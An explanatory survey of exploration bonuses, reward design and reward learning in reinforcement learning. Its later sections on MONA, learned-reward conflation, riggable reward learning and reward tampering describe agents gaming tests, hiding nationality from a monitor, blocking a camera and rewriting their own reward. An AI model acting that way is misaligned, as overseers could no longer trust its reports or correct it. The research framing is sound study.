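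These results show that one loss can both train the representation and supply the exploration bonus when the environment is close to deterministic. Guo and colleagues name randomness in the environment's responses as the method's main limitation. None of their four ablations trained the representation on one loss and took the bonus from another, so the experiments don't show that sharing one loss was better than using two. The bonus also doesn't fade by itself, because the program divides it by its recent spread. It stays roughly the same size even if every error shrinks at the same rate.

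### Which bonuses favour the better explorer

A high game score shows that a bonus helped the agent find reward, but not whether the policies that earn the most bonus also learn the most. Viteri and colleagues studied this question with their alarm machine. The agent either inspects at startup to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, or plays with the random display, whose odds it already knows. It hears the alarm in either mode.

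Their criterion compares the records that two explorers would collect. Explorer A is at least as good as explorer B if someone holding A's records could forge B's, with the right probabilities in every possible world. The forger may use random numbers but doesn't know which world is the real one. The error in forging a record $T$ from a record $E$ is

$$\delta(E,T) = \inf_{G}\ \sup_{Q}\ d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(G E(Q),\, T(Q)\big)$$

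where $G$ is the forger's method, $Q$ is a possible world, and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the forged and genuine records give to any event. A may collect for as long as it likes before the forgery begins.

A forger who has the record of an agent that inspects can copy the alarm record and invent the digits and colours from the known odds. An agent that plays with the display never gets the startup answer. However long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later or never, so any rule for guessing is wrong at least half the time in one of those cases. For an agent that inspects with probability $s$, the error is $(1-s)/2$, and more time doesn't reduce it.

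The count-based bonus, which favours the display, fails this test. So does a reward for surprise, $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability the agent assigned to what it observed. While the display runs, each of its observations has a random colour and so gives a reward of one bit, although the agent learns nothing from it. At every discount factor below 1, all policies that maximise this reward skip inspection. The same is true of empowerment, which rewards the agent's influence over what it will observe. Pressing buttons changes the digits, so a running display gives more reward than a blank one.

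Information gain passes at every discount factor below 1. Without a discount, the two modes tie because both yield two bits in the long run. Under Viteri and colleagues' prior, an agent that has waited long enough is almost certain that a silent alarm will stay silent, even though no finite wait can rule out a later ring.

Other rewards for changing beliefs pass on the alarm but fail elsewhere. In another test, one action reveals four unknown bits at once, while a different action reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. The totals below, without a discount, follow from the formulas for the four rewards:

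| Reward for a change in beliefs | Four bits at once | Three bits in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier (squared change in each probability) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute change in each probability | 1.88 | 3 |
| Hellinger (squared change in each square root) | 1.5 | 1.76 |

The last two rewards measure how much an agent's beliefs change. An agent that maximises either one prefers to learn less, because several small changes can earn more total reward than one large change.

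Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain and the Brier reward always favour the better explorer if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. They also construct a score that works for any set of worlds by adding up the forging errors over a suitable list of possible records, but no algorithm can compute it in general.

The theorems are about policies that maximise each reward exactly, not about what an agent will learn during training, when it may try both modes many times and keep the data. The alarm machine is also an unusually harsh example, because the choice at startup is permanent. If the agent could inspect later, it would lose only time by playing with the display.

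### An ideal agent needs no bonus

The strongest objection to all these bonuses is that an ideal agent explores without one, because information helps it earn more task reward later.

An agent has ten pulls on a machine with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 0.6 every time. The right lever gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. Pulling the right lever gives 0.5 on average, so an agent that looks only at the next pull always chooses the left and earns 6. An agent that plans ahead tries the right lever first, then stays with it if the reward is 1 and switches to the left if it is 0. Each of the remaining nine pulls then gives 0.8 on average, so the agent's expected total is 0.5 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.7.

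The trial loses 0.1 in reward and gains an average of 0.2 on each later pull, so it is worth making whenever at least two pulls remain, but never on the last one. A count-based bonus for the untried lever would be the same in both cases. The planning agent also ignores information that can't affect its reward. If a third lever gave no reward and revealed whether an unrelated alarm would ever ring, this agent would never pull it, but an agent rewarded for information gain might.

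The general method treats the agent's beliefs $b$ as part of the state:

$$V(s,b) = \max_a\ \mathbb{E}\,\big[\,r^E + \gamma V(s',b')\,\big]$$

Here $b'$ is the belief after seeing the result of the action. $V$ already includes the value of information, because better beliefs lead to better choices later. Such a problem is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. The standard version uses only the task reward, but Caron and colleagues add an information bonus to it.

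Practical agents can't compute this. The example has only three possible states of belief about the right lever: unknown, good and bad. If each lever instead pays 1 with some unknown probability, the agent must track the wins and losses on each lever, and after 100 pulls of two levers there are 176,851 possible combinations. With ten levers there are about $5 \times 10^{21}$. For independent levers with discounted payments, a method called the Gittins index avoids this growth by scoring each lever separately. It doesn't extend to environments in which actions also change the state. In those environments, the agent needs beliefs about what every action does in every state, and has to plan over all the ways those beliefs could change.

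The ideal agent's behavior also depends on its starting beliefs. If it thinks the right lever has only a 1% chance of being good, trying it is worthwhile only if at least 149 pulls remain. That threshold is correct if the 1% estimate is correct. In a task like DeepSea, where the agent sees no sign of the goal until it arrives, a badly chosen prior could stop it from ever looking.

When the value of information for a task is too hard to compute, a bonus can serve as an easily computed substitute, and its designer should judge it by how well it approximates that value. This standard assumes that the task is already settled. A designer may instead want to choose the task after the agent has gathered data, in which case there is no task reward yet from which to calculate the information's value. A Bayesian can reply that the agent should hold beliefs about which task is coming, but someone still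 has to specify the possible tasks and a reward for each.

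## The task objective and the reward the agent is trained on

A bonus that stands in for the value of information makes the agent's reward differ from what the designer wants. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes this difference using a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice chooses a task, then looks for a reward function that will get Bob to do it. On this view, reward is a means of getting the task done, so Alice should judge it by the behaviour it produces, even if it looks nothing like her goal.

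### Choosing a reward by its results

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned Alice's choice into a search problem. The optimal reward function for an agent $A$ is

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P}\ \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\, M\rangle}\,\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $R_A$ is the set of candidate reward functions and $M$ is an environment drawn from a distribution $P$. The history $h$ is everything that happens during the agent's lifetime in $M$, where it learns only from $r$. The fitness function $F$ is used only to score that history by the designer's standard.

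In one experiment, a simulated animal lives on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry again one step after eating. After drinking, it has a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty, and it can't eat while thirsty. Fitness rises by 1 for every step without hunger, so drinking doesn't increase it directly.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving one number for every combination of hunger and thirst. For each function they simulated lifetimes of 75,000 steps, with the food and water in randomly chosen corners, and averaged the fitness. The best reward function was:

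| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The animal is hungry nearly all the time, so the upper row matters most. That row amounts to a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best function based on fitness alone penalised thirst, and fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Some functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that the animal ate too little.

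With unlimited time, the learning algorithm would discover even without a thirst penalty that a trip to the water leads to more food. The penalty presumably helps because the animal's life is short and it learns to make the trip earlier with the penalty than without it.

A second experiment produced something closer to curiosity. Closed boxes contained food only in the second half of the animal's life. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions reduced the penalty for hunger from 0.05 to 0.01 whenever a box had just opened. The animal therefore practised opening empty boxes for 10,000 steps and could feed itself as soon as food appeared.

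The reward for opening boxes is hard to classify as either an exploration bonus or part of the task reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that no computational feature separates the two, and that rewards differ in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to success. Eating raises fitness at once, drinking raises it after a walk, and opening an empty box may raise it thousands of steps later.

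### Rewards fitted to an agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that giving an agent a reward different from the designer's own goal can help when the agent has limited foresight, perception or learning ability.

In their clearest example, a bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants as many worms eaten as possible. The bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but it sees the worm only when standing on it, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked.

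Sorg and colleagues searched over rewards of the form

$$R_I = \beta_E\,\phi_E + \beta_c\Big(1 - \frac{1}{c}\Big)$$

where $\phi_E$ is 1 just after the bird eats and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. An action last taken two steps ago adds 0.5 before weighting, and one last taken ten steps ago adds 0.9. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for this recency bonus. In the notation of the mixed reward, that is a $\lambda$ of about 6.7.

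| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Limited bird, designer's reward | 0.0086 |
| Limited bird, best internal reward | 74.5 |
| Bird that tracks where the worm could be | 115.3 |

With the designer's own reward, the bird ate fewer than two worms per 200,000-step run on average, probably because it kept returning to a corridor where it had once found a worm when the next worm was in another corridor. The recency bonus makes the bird visit all three corridors.

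This bonus never fades, and it shouldn't in this environment, because the worm may now be in a corridor that was empty a minute ago. The usual rule that an exploration bonus must shrink depends on the agent's knowledge staying true.

The best bonus can even be negative where a curiosity bonus would be positive. In another of Sorg and colleagues' environments, the bird's sensors couldn't distinguish two positions inside a dark room. The best internal reward penalised the bird for being where its model made errors, so it took a longer route to avoid those places and ate about six times as many worms as it did with the designer's reward.

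The internal reward's advantage disappears for an agent without limits. Sorg and colleagues let the bird see the worm from anywhere and varied how many steps ahead it planned. The internal reward helped at intermediate depths, but from eight steps onward, enough to reach any worm, the designer's reward was optimal. They conjecture that the advantage disappears for unlimited agents in general.

Mixing a bonus into the reward can therefore be the right choice for a limited learner, and every practical agent is limited. Anyone who wants to separate task reward from bonus needs to show that separation works better for their agent. These experiments don't show whether it does, because they compare mixed rewards with unmixed ones and include no agent with separate policies for exploration and the task.

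They also depend on keeping the designer's objective separate from the mixture, because the search can find a good mixture only by scoring every candidate on that objective over whole simulated lifetimes. A designer who can do only a few training runs has to guess the weights, and the sharp peak at 0.04 suggests that guesses will often miss. The search would also have to be repeated for a better planner.

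### What one number can express

Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that the designer's objective can itself take the form of a sum of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* treats a goal as a set of preferences between gambles, where each gamble assigns probabilities to possible histories. It proves that some reward and discount reproduce these preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms:

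- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** A designer who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- **Independence.** A designer who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same toss between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
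- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by $\gamma(t)$, a number from 0 to 1.

The score $u$ of a history that begins with step $t$ and continues as $h$ is then

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

All but the last axiom are the standard axioms of expected utility, and they already guarantee a score for every complete history. The reward at each step could equal the change in that score, but computing it might require the entire history. The last axiom, temporal γ-indifference, allows a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step.

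Reasonable goals can violate these axioms. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as possible while using at most 10 units of energy per shift on average. Under plan A it makes 4 deliveries with 10 units, and under plan B it makes 6 with 12. B exceeds the limit, so the designer prefers A. If a coin toss cancels half of all shifts, the averages fall to 2 deliveries with 5 units under A and 3 with 6 under B. Both plans now meet the limit, so the designer prefers B, and this reversal violates independence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses a similar example to show that goals with a limit on a second quantity can violate both independence and continuity. Maximising task return subject to a minimum amount of exploration is a goal of this kind.

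Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no Markov reward even when nothing is random. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do. A smaller case shows why. An agent visits two rooms in turn, each with a red and a green button, and its task is to press a different colour in each room. If a Markov reward makes both red-then-green and green-then-red optimal, both buttons must be best choices in each room. Pressing red in both rooms is then optimal too, although it fails the task.

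Such tasks are common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, usually with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. Their algorithm finds a reward when one exists and reports when none exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so Alice needs to know where Bob will work. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives the exact conditions under which a reward can express tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

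Adding the last button pressed to the state solves the problem of the two rooms, because a reward of 1 for changing colour then expresses the task. Exploration bonuses also require memory in the state. A bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ depends on how often the agent has visited a square, which can't be determined from the square alone. A reward of 1 for reaching the bottom of the column is Markov, but the sum of that reward and the bonus depends on history unless the state also contains the visit counts.

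### Adding up several objectives

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton claimed in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising reward is sufficient to produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. *Scalar reward is not enough* accepts this for some abilities, including imitation and the acquisition of knowledge, but objects to compressing several objectives into one weighted sum.

Suppose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety. If speed has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, the totals are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so no weighting selects the balanced policy. The mixed reward is also a weighted sum, so there may be balances of task success and exploration that no $\lambda$ will produce.

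How much this matters depends on what the designer cares about. Choosing between the two extreme policies by coin toss gives an average of (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) in both speed and safety. The balanced policy is better only if each run must be both reasonably fast and reasonably safe. A strict priority, such as putting safety first and using speed only to break ties, violates continuity, and in general no weighted sum can represent it.

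The reply also points out that an agent that receives its rewards separately can learn about goals it isn't currently pursuing, and so adapt quickly when priorities change. This matters for exploration because designers expect to change the bonus's weight, $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, a reward of about 1 could mean that the agent has reached the goal for the thousandth time or entered an empty square for the first time. If the agent records only the total, it can't recalculate its past rewards when the designer sets $\lambda$ to 0.

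### Whether agents pursue reward

All of these results assume an agent that maximises its reward. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that trained agents mostly won't have reward as their goal. An agent that did, which he calls a "reward optimizer", would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. His argument is about policy gradient methods without a world model.

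Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot learns what the button does. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, since training has never strengthened decisions made for the sake of reward. A robot that cares about tidying could also foresee that pressing the button would train it to keep pressing, so less rubbish would reach the bin.

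Training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this selects just as strongly for agents that seek anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, agents that seek red objects do as well as agents that seek reward. He expects intelligent agents to care about reward somewhat, as many people do, but not as their main motive.

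Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that once an agent understands its situation well, it will tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour choosing actions for their expected reward. Leaving some actions untried would protect the tidy robot only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden added that the real difficulty is small, frequent mismatches, because an agent trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

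Byrnes took a middle position in the same discussion. An agent whose early rewards all came from completed tasks might end up wanting the task, the reward or both, so he claimed only that it won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how often the reward fails to match the task during training, and on whether the agent tries the actions that reveal the mismatch. Turner's argument is strongest when the mismatch involves a button the agent has never pressed, while Christiano's is strongest when the agent regularly encounters errors in the reward.

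In December 2025 Byrnes returned to the question in *Reward Function Design*, part of a call for research into which reward functions would produce agents that aren't ruthless. He points out that an agent that plans judges each plan by its learned value function, since the reward arrives only after it has acted. Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Taking the drug would be rewarding, but they decide by their learned values, which count against it. Some people with an addiction even take medicine that blocks the drug's reward.

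Training gradually brings an agent's learned values closer to the reward function. Byrnes warns that an agent whose values fit that function too closely exploits errors in that function, and that if training stops earlier, what the agent wants depends on the order of its experiences and on how it extends old concepts to new situations. He adds that most reinforcement learning algorithms produce reward-maximising behaviour given unlimited time in a finite, fully explored environment. Outside those conditions, whether the agent maximises reward depends on the algorithm and the training.

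### Novelty as a goal

These arguments suggest different answers for an agent trained on an exploration bonus, though what follows is inference, not experimental evidence. If Turner is right, the bonus strengthens whatever the agent was doing when it found something new, which in a building might be opening doors. The agent would end up with a habit of opening doors and no interest in novelty itself.

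But the bonus for opening a door shrinks each time the agent opens it, unlike the reward for tidying up rubbish, so any fixed habit soon stops earning the bonus. A policy that keeps track of where it has been and goes elsewhere continues to earn it. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger for an exploration bonus than for most task rewards, since the mismatch between habit and reward appears constantly during training.

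A policy needs memory to seek novelty by itself, because an agent that sees only its present surroundings can't tell a first visit from a hundredth. An agent without memory may still look curious during training, because each update redirects it towards whatever currently earns the bonus. If its developers stop the updates, it keeps the habits it had then. An agent with memory, trained in many different buildings, could learn the general rule of going where it hasn't been.

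Byrnes's two dangers also have counterparts here. An agent whose values fit a prediction-error bonus too closely would seek out a screen of static. An agent whose values stopped changing early might keep opening doors long after every room was familiar. If the designer reduces the bonus weight to 0 and continues training, either tendency should weaken where it reduces task reward, but training does little to remove it where it doesn't.

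Developers could test whether the agent seeks novelty by switching off learning and putting it in an unfamiliar building. They would let it explore part of the building, then offer it a choice between an ordinary door to a room it has already seen and an odd-looking hatch to one it hasn't. Repeatedly choosing the hatch, and still choosing the new room when the door and hatch changed places, would be evidence that it does. An agent with only a habit of opening doors would take the door each time.

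## Learning an objective while acting on it

Sorg and colleagues could search for a good internal reward because they already had a way to score the results. When nobody can specify such a score, developers often use a reward model that predicts what people would choose. The agent then takes this prediction as its objective, so errors too small to matter in a prediction can determine what the agent does. If the reward model keeps learning while the agent acts, the agent may also be able to influence what the model learns.

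### A small share of value

As with the clips that end in square 3, a reward learned from people's choices tends to contain value as well as reward, which Marklund and colleagues call conflation. A learned reward $\hat r$ conflates the true reward $r$ with the value function $V_*$ to degree $\beta$ if, for some positive number $c$ and some constant $k$,

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

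with $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. The numbers $c$ and $k$ allow for rescaling and shifting.

Their example has three states. The agent gets 0 in the common state, −1 at the instrumental goal (a step on the way) and a large reward $M$ at the terminal goal. It can choose to move or stay. Moving from the common state reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Moving from the instrumental goal always reaches the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state. An agent that always moves spends time in the three states in the proportions $1:\epsilon:\epsilon$, so its average reward is

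$$\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}$$

With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is 0.97. With the common state set to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 97 and the terminal goal about 99. If 5% of the learned reward is value, the instrumental goal's learned reward is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97, or about 3.9.

| Policy | Average true reward | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.97 | 1.02 |
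| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the instrumental goal and stay there | −1 | 3.90 |

An agent that stays at the instrumental goal collects a learned reward of 3.9 at every step, while one that always moves reaches the terminal goal only about once in 102 steps. Maximising the learned reward therefore produces the worst possible policy under the true reward. In this example, the best policy under the learned reward changes once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.02.

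Marklund and colleagues prove in their first theorem that for any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, the agent ends up with an average of −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. Their proof assumes that $\epsilon$ is below $\beta/3$ and $M$ is above $9/\beta^2$. For $\beta = 0.05$, this bound on $M$ is 3,600, although the table shows that 100 can be enough.

The second theorem is the earlier result about comparisons of single steps, which can make the learned reward equal to value plus a constant. The third applies this to the three states. After such training, the agent stays at the instrumental goal whenever

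$$M > \frac{1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1-\epsilon^2}$$

At $\epsilon = 0.01$ the right-hand side is about 1.01. Passing through the instrumental goal reduces the return by 1, so the terminal goal is worth reaching only if $M$ is above 1. The learned reward therefore fails in almost every case where the terminal goal is worth reaching.

Conflation is harmful in this environment because the agent can only rarely visit the states with high reward, but can often visit some states that have high value and give far less reward than average. If $\epsilon$ were 1, the agent could reach the terminal goal on every third step. Always moving would then remain the best policy even if the learned reward were pure value, though only by 33.3 to 33.

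Marklund and colleagues proved the harm only for this three-state example and left a general theorem for later work. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real reward models, whose errors are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. Their evidence from larger environments is suggestive and comes from Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung. A video shows a high learned reward as the agent climbs. In *Private Eye*, the agent moved back and forth below a suspect's window, but it sometimes jumped and missed, so the reward model may also have been rewarding near-catches.

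They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Treatment begins by asking a patient to resist for perhaps a minute, then for longer. A reward learned from professional therapists' transcripts might reward each short success, and the therapist can't collect more reward from a patient who is cured. The policy with the highest learned reward might therefore keep asking patients to resist for only one minute. Similarly, an agent that people want to shut down may receive a conflated reward for steps towards shutting down, which it can only repeat while it stays on.

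Rewards written by hand can cause the same problem. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent steering a bicycle received reward for getting closer to its goal and learned to circle the goal indefinitely. (Potential-based shaping, published a year later, is a way to reward progress without changing which policies are best.)

### Separating goals from expectations

Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may prefer ice cream but want to stay healthy. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. The common method for learning rewards can't distinguish the two cases, because it assumes that people choose between clips of behavior based only on the reward within each clip.

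Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, add what the person expects afterwards. They score a clip by its bootstrapped return, the reward within it plus the value of the state in which it ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The scores determine the choice probabilities as in the common recipe. Training then fits $r$ and $V$ together, and the agent maximises only $r$.

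The choice of clips determines what a comparison reveals. If rewards depend only on the state, two one-step clips that start in the same state contain the same reward and differ only in where they end, so choices between them reveal only value, not reward. In the three-state example, a more useful comparison is between a clip in which the agent spends two steps in the common state before reaching the instrumental goal and one in which it spends those two steps at the instrumental goal and stays there. Both clips end in the same state, so $V$ cancels. The scores differ by 2, and under the model, people would choose the first clip 88% of the time.

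The method can also handle false beliefs. Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step on its way to a treasure. Clip A takes one step and ends at the left edge of the grid, while clip B takes two steps and gets closer to the treasure. A has the higher total reward, −1 compared with −2. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end will still prefer B, but someone who wrongly believes that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, near the treasure, will prefer A.

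Knox and colleagues proposed explaining choices by advantage, the value of each action minus the value of the best one available. If the agent knows that the grid doesn't wrap around and assumes the person knows it too, this model leads it to infer that the person wants the robot at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy's model puts the mistaken belief in $V$ and keeps the treasure's reward in $r$.

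They prove that if $r$ and $V$ together reproduce someone's preferences between clips, $r$ alone reproduces that person's preferences between whole futures, even when the beliefs behind $V$ are false. The theorem assumes that a reward function can express the preferences between futures. It also assumes that the person compares clips by imagining how each would continue, using one consistent picture of the environment in which the end of a clip has no permanent effect. A single chess game that ends forever in a win or a loss doesn't satisfy the second assumption, though a long series of games could.

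If people choose by the reward inside the clip alone, the model still recovers the right reward, with a constant $V$. However, Van Roy (2025) points out in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* that people may track different features of a situation than the agent does. The learning process would then have to discover those features as well as their rewards. Comparing many long clips may also take more human effort than is available. Marklund and colleagues doubt that perfect separation is achievable, and in the three-state example a learned reward with 3% value left in it would still fail.

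### Approval one step at a time

Another approach leaves value in the reward and shortens the agent's horizon. In the method of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", an overseer estimates how much each action will help with what comes later. The overseer can be a person or another model. The agent is trained to choose the action with the highest total for the current step:

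$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\,\big[\,r(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Rewards from later steps don't count.

The three-state example shows why value is safe to use this way. Suppose the approval for an action is the value of the state it leads to, and the agent maximizes only its next approval. At the instrumental goal, moving earns 99 and staying earns 97, so the agent moves. In the common state, moving earns 0.97 on average and staying earns 0, so it moves there too. Always moving is the best policy under the true reward. An agent that added up the same approvals over time would instead stay at the instrumental goal and collect 97 at every step, compared with an average of 1.9 for always moving. It would choose wrongly because value already includes future reward, so adding up values counts the same reward repeatedly.

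The overseer still has to rank neighbouring states correctly. At the instrumental goal, its approval for leaving is only 2 higher than its approval for staying, so overrating staying by 3 would keep the agent there.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return from an undesired plan that takes several steps. They prove that MONA's one-step objective gives the agent an incentive to influence its current reward and approval but not later ones, so it gains nothing by preparing to cheat later. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments.

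In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that earned reward for passing them. The tests earned reward for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Ordinary training produced easy tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better results on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had prompted the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they believe this affected what it explored and learned.

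The second environment involved artificial loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. Judging applicants by whether their cash flow was positive would give the correct decision 70% of the time, while judging them by nationality would always give it. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the difference in its decision. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. MONA's performance didn't change, and its score was about the best possible without using nationality.

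The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide its reasoning. In one run they accidentally reversed the monitor's reward to favor mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still encoded nationality without naming it.

The third environment was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned a reward of 1, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. An agent that blocked the camera could earn the reward for both boxes. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box, as intended. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for it to do the task and too short for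 it to learn to block the camera.

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another loan experiment, a frozen model made the decision from the rewritten text, and the result was used as approval for the rewriting. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, because that helped the frozen model decide. Approval therefore has to reflect what an overseer expects an action to achieve rather than what it achieved. Even a prediction market could be an unsafe source of approval, since traders who noticed the hidden signal might forecast success without saying why.

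MONA's main drawback is that the agent can learn only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues think it would struggle to learn a move like the one AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Designers can make the steps smaller, and must make each one small enough for the overseer to judge. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and preferred better monitoring for them. They proposed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

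### Influencing what the reward becomes

An agent that learns its reward function while acting on it can choose experiences that lead to an easier objective. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as its reward function. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its objective by choosing whom to ask, and it gets more reward by asking the mother.

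They call such a process riggable. A learning process is unriggable if, from any point onward, the expected reward function

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Here $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations, and $P(R \mid h)$ is the probability that the process settles on reward function $R$ after that history.

A riggable process can lead the agent to choose an action that is worse under every objective it might have. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because a banker's reward of 10, minus 1, is more than a doctor's reward of 1. But asking the father would have given 1 more under either reward function alone.

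An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated. For example, suppose an agent is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions (one rewards a white win, the other a black win), so that it gets the reward if its side loses. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

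Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's experience only provides evidence about those facts. If the parents always agree, either parent's answer is evidence of this kind.

Armstrong and colleagues tested these differences on a small grid where every move costs 0.1. The money and the stethoscope are each one step from the start, the father is one step away and the mother two. The standard agent adopts the first answer it hears, and before asking it gives each reward function half the weight. A second agent uses the answer the mother would give if it followed a fixed default plan of walking straight to her. Its own choices can't change that answer, so its learning is uninfluenceable. The table takes the mother's answer as correct:

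| What the parents would say | Standard agent's plan | Return it expects | Its true return | True return of the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each gives either answer with equal probability | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

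In the first row, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but its reward changes only when it hears her say it, so it makes a pointless trip. In the second, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids asking. In the third, it asks the father only because he is nearer.

This remedy requires designers to choose the default plan in advance and define what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the protection conflicts with the wish to correct an agent as problems appear.

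### Judging plans by the current reward

An agent might also interfere with the process that produces its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways it could do so. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the program that computes the reward or the feedback that trains that program. In input tampering, it changes the information the program receives, for example by misleading a sensor. Reward-function tampering is possible even in certain versions of *Super Mario*, where a bug lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. An agent could use this bug to set its own score.

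The running example is a grid with one diamond and three rocks. The reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. Suppose the agent finds a switch that makes the reward program count rocks as diamonds. It will receive 4 if it uses the switch and delivers everything, but only 1 if it leaves the switch alone and delivers just the diamond. An agent that plans for the reward it will actually receive therefore uses the switch.

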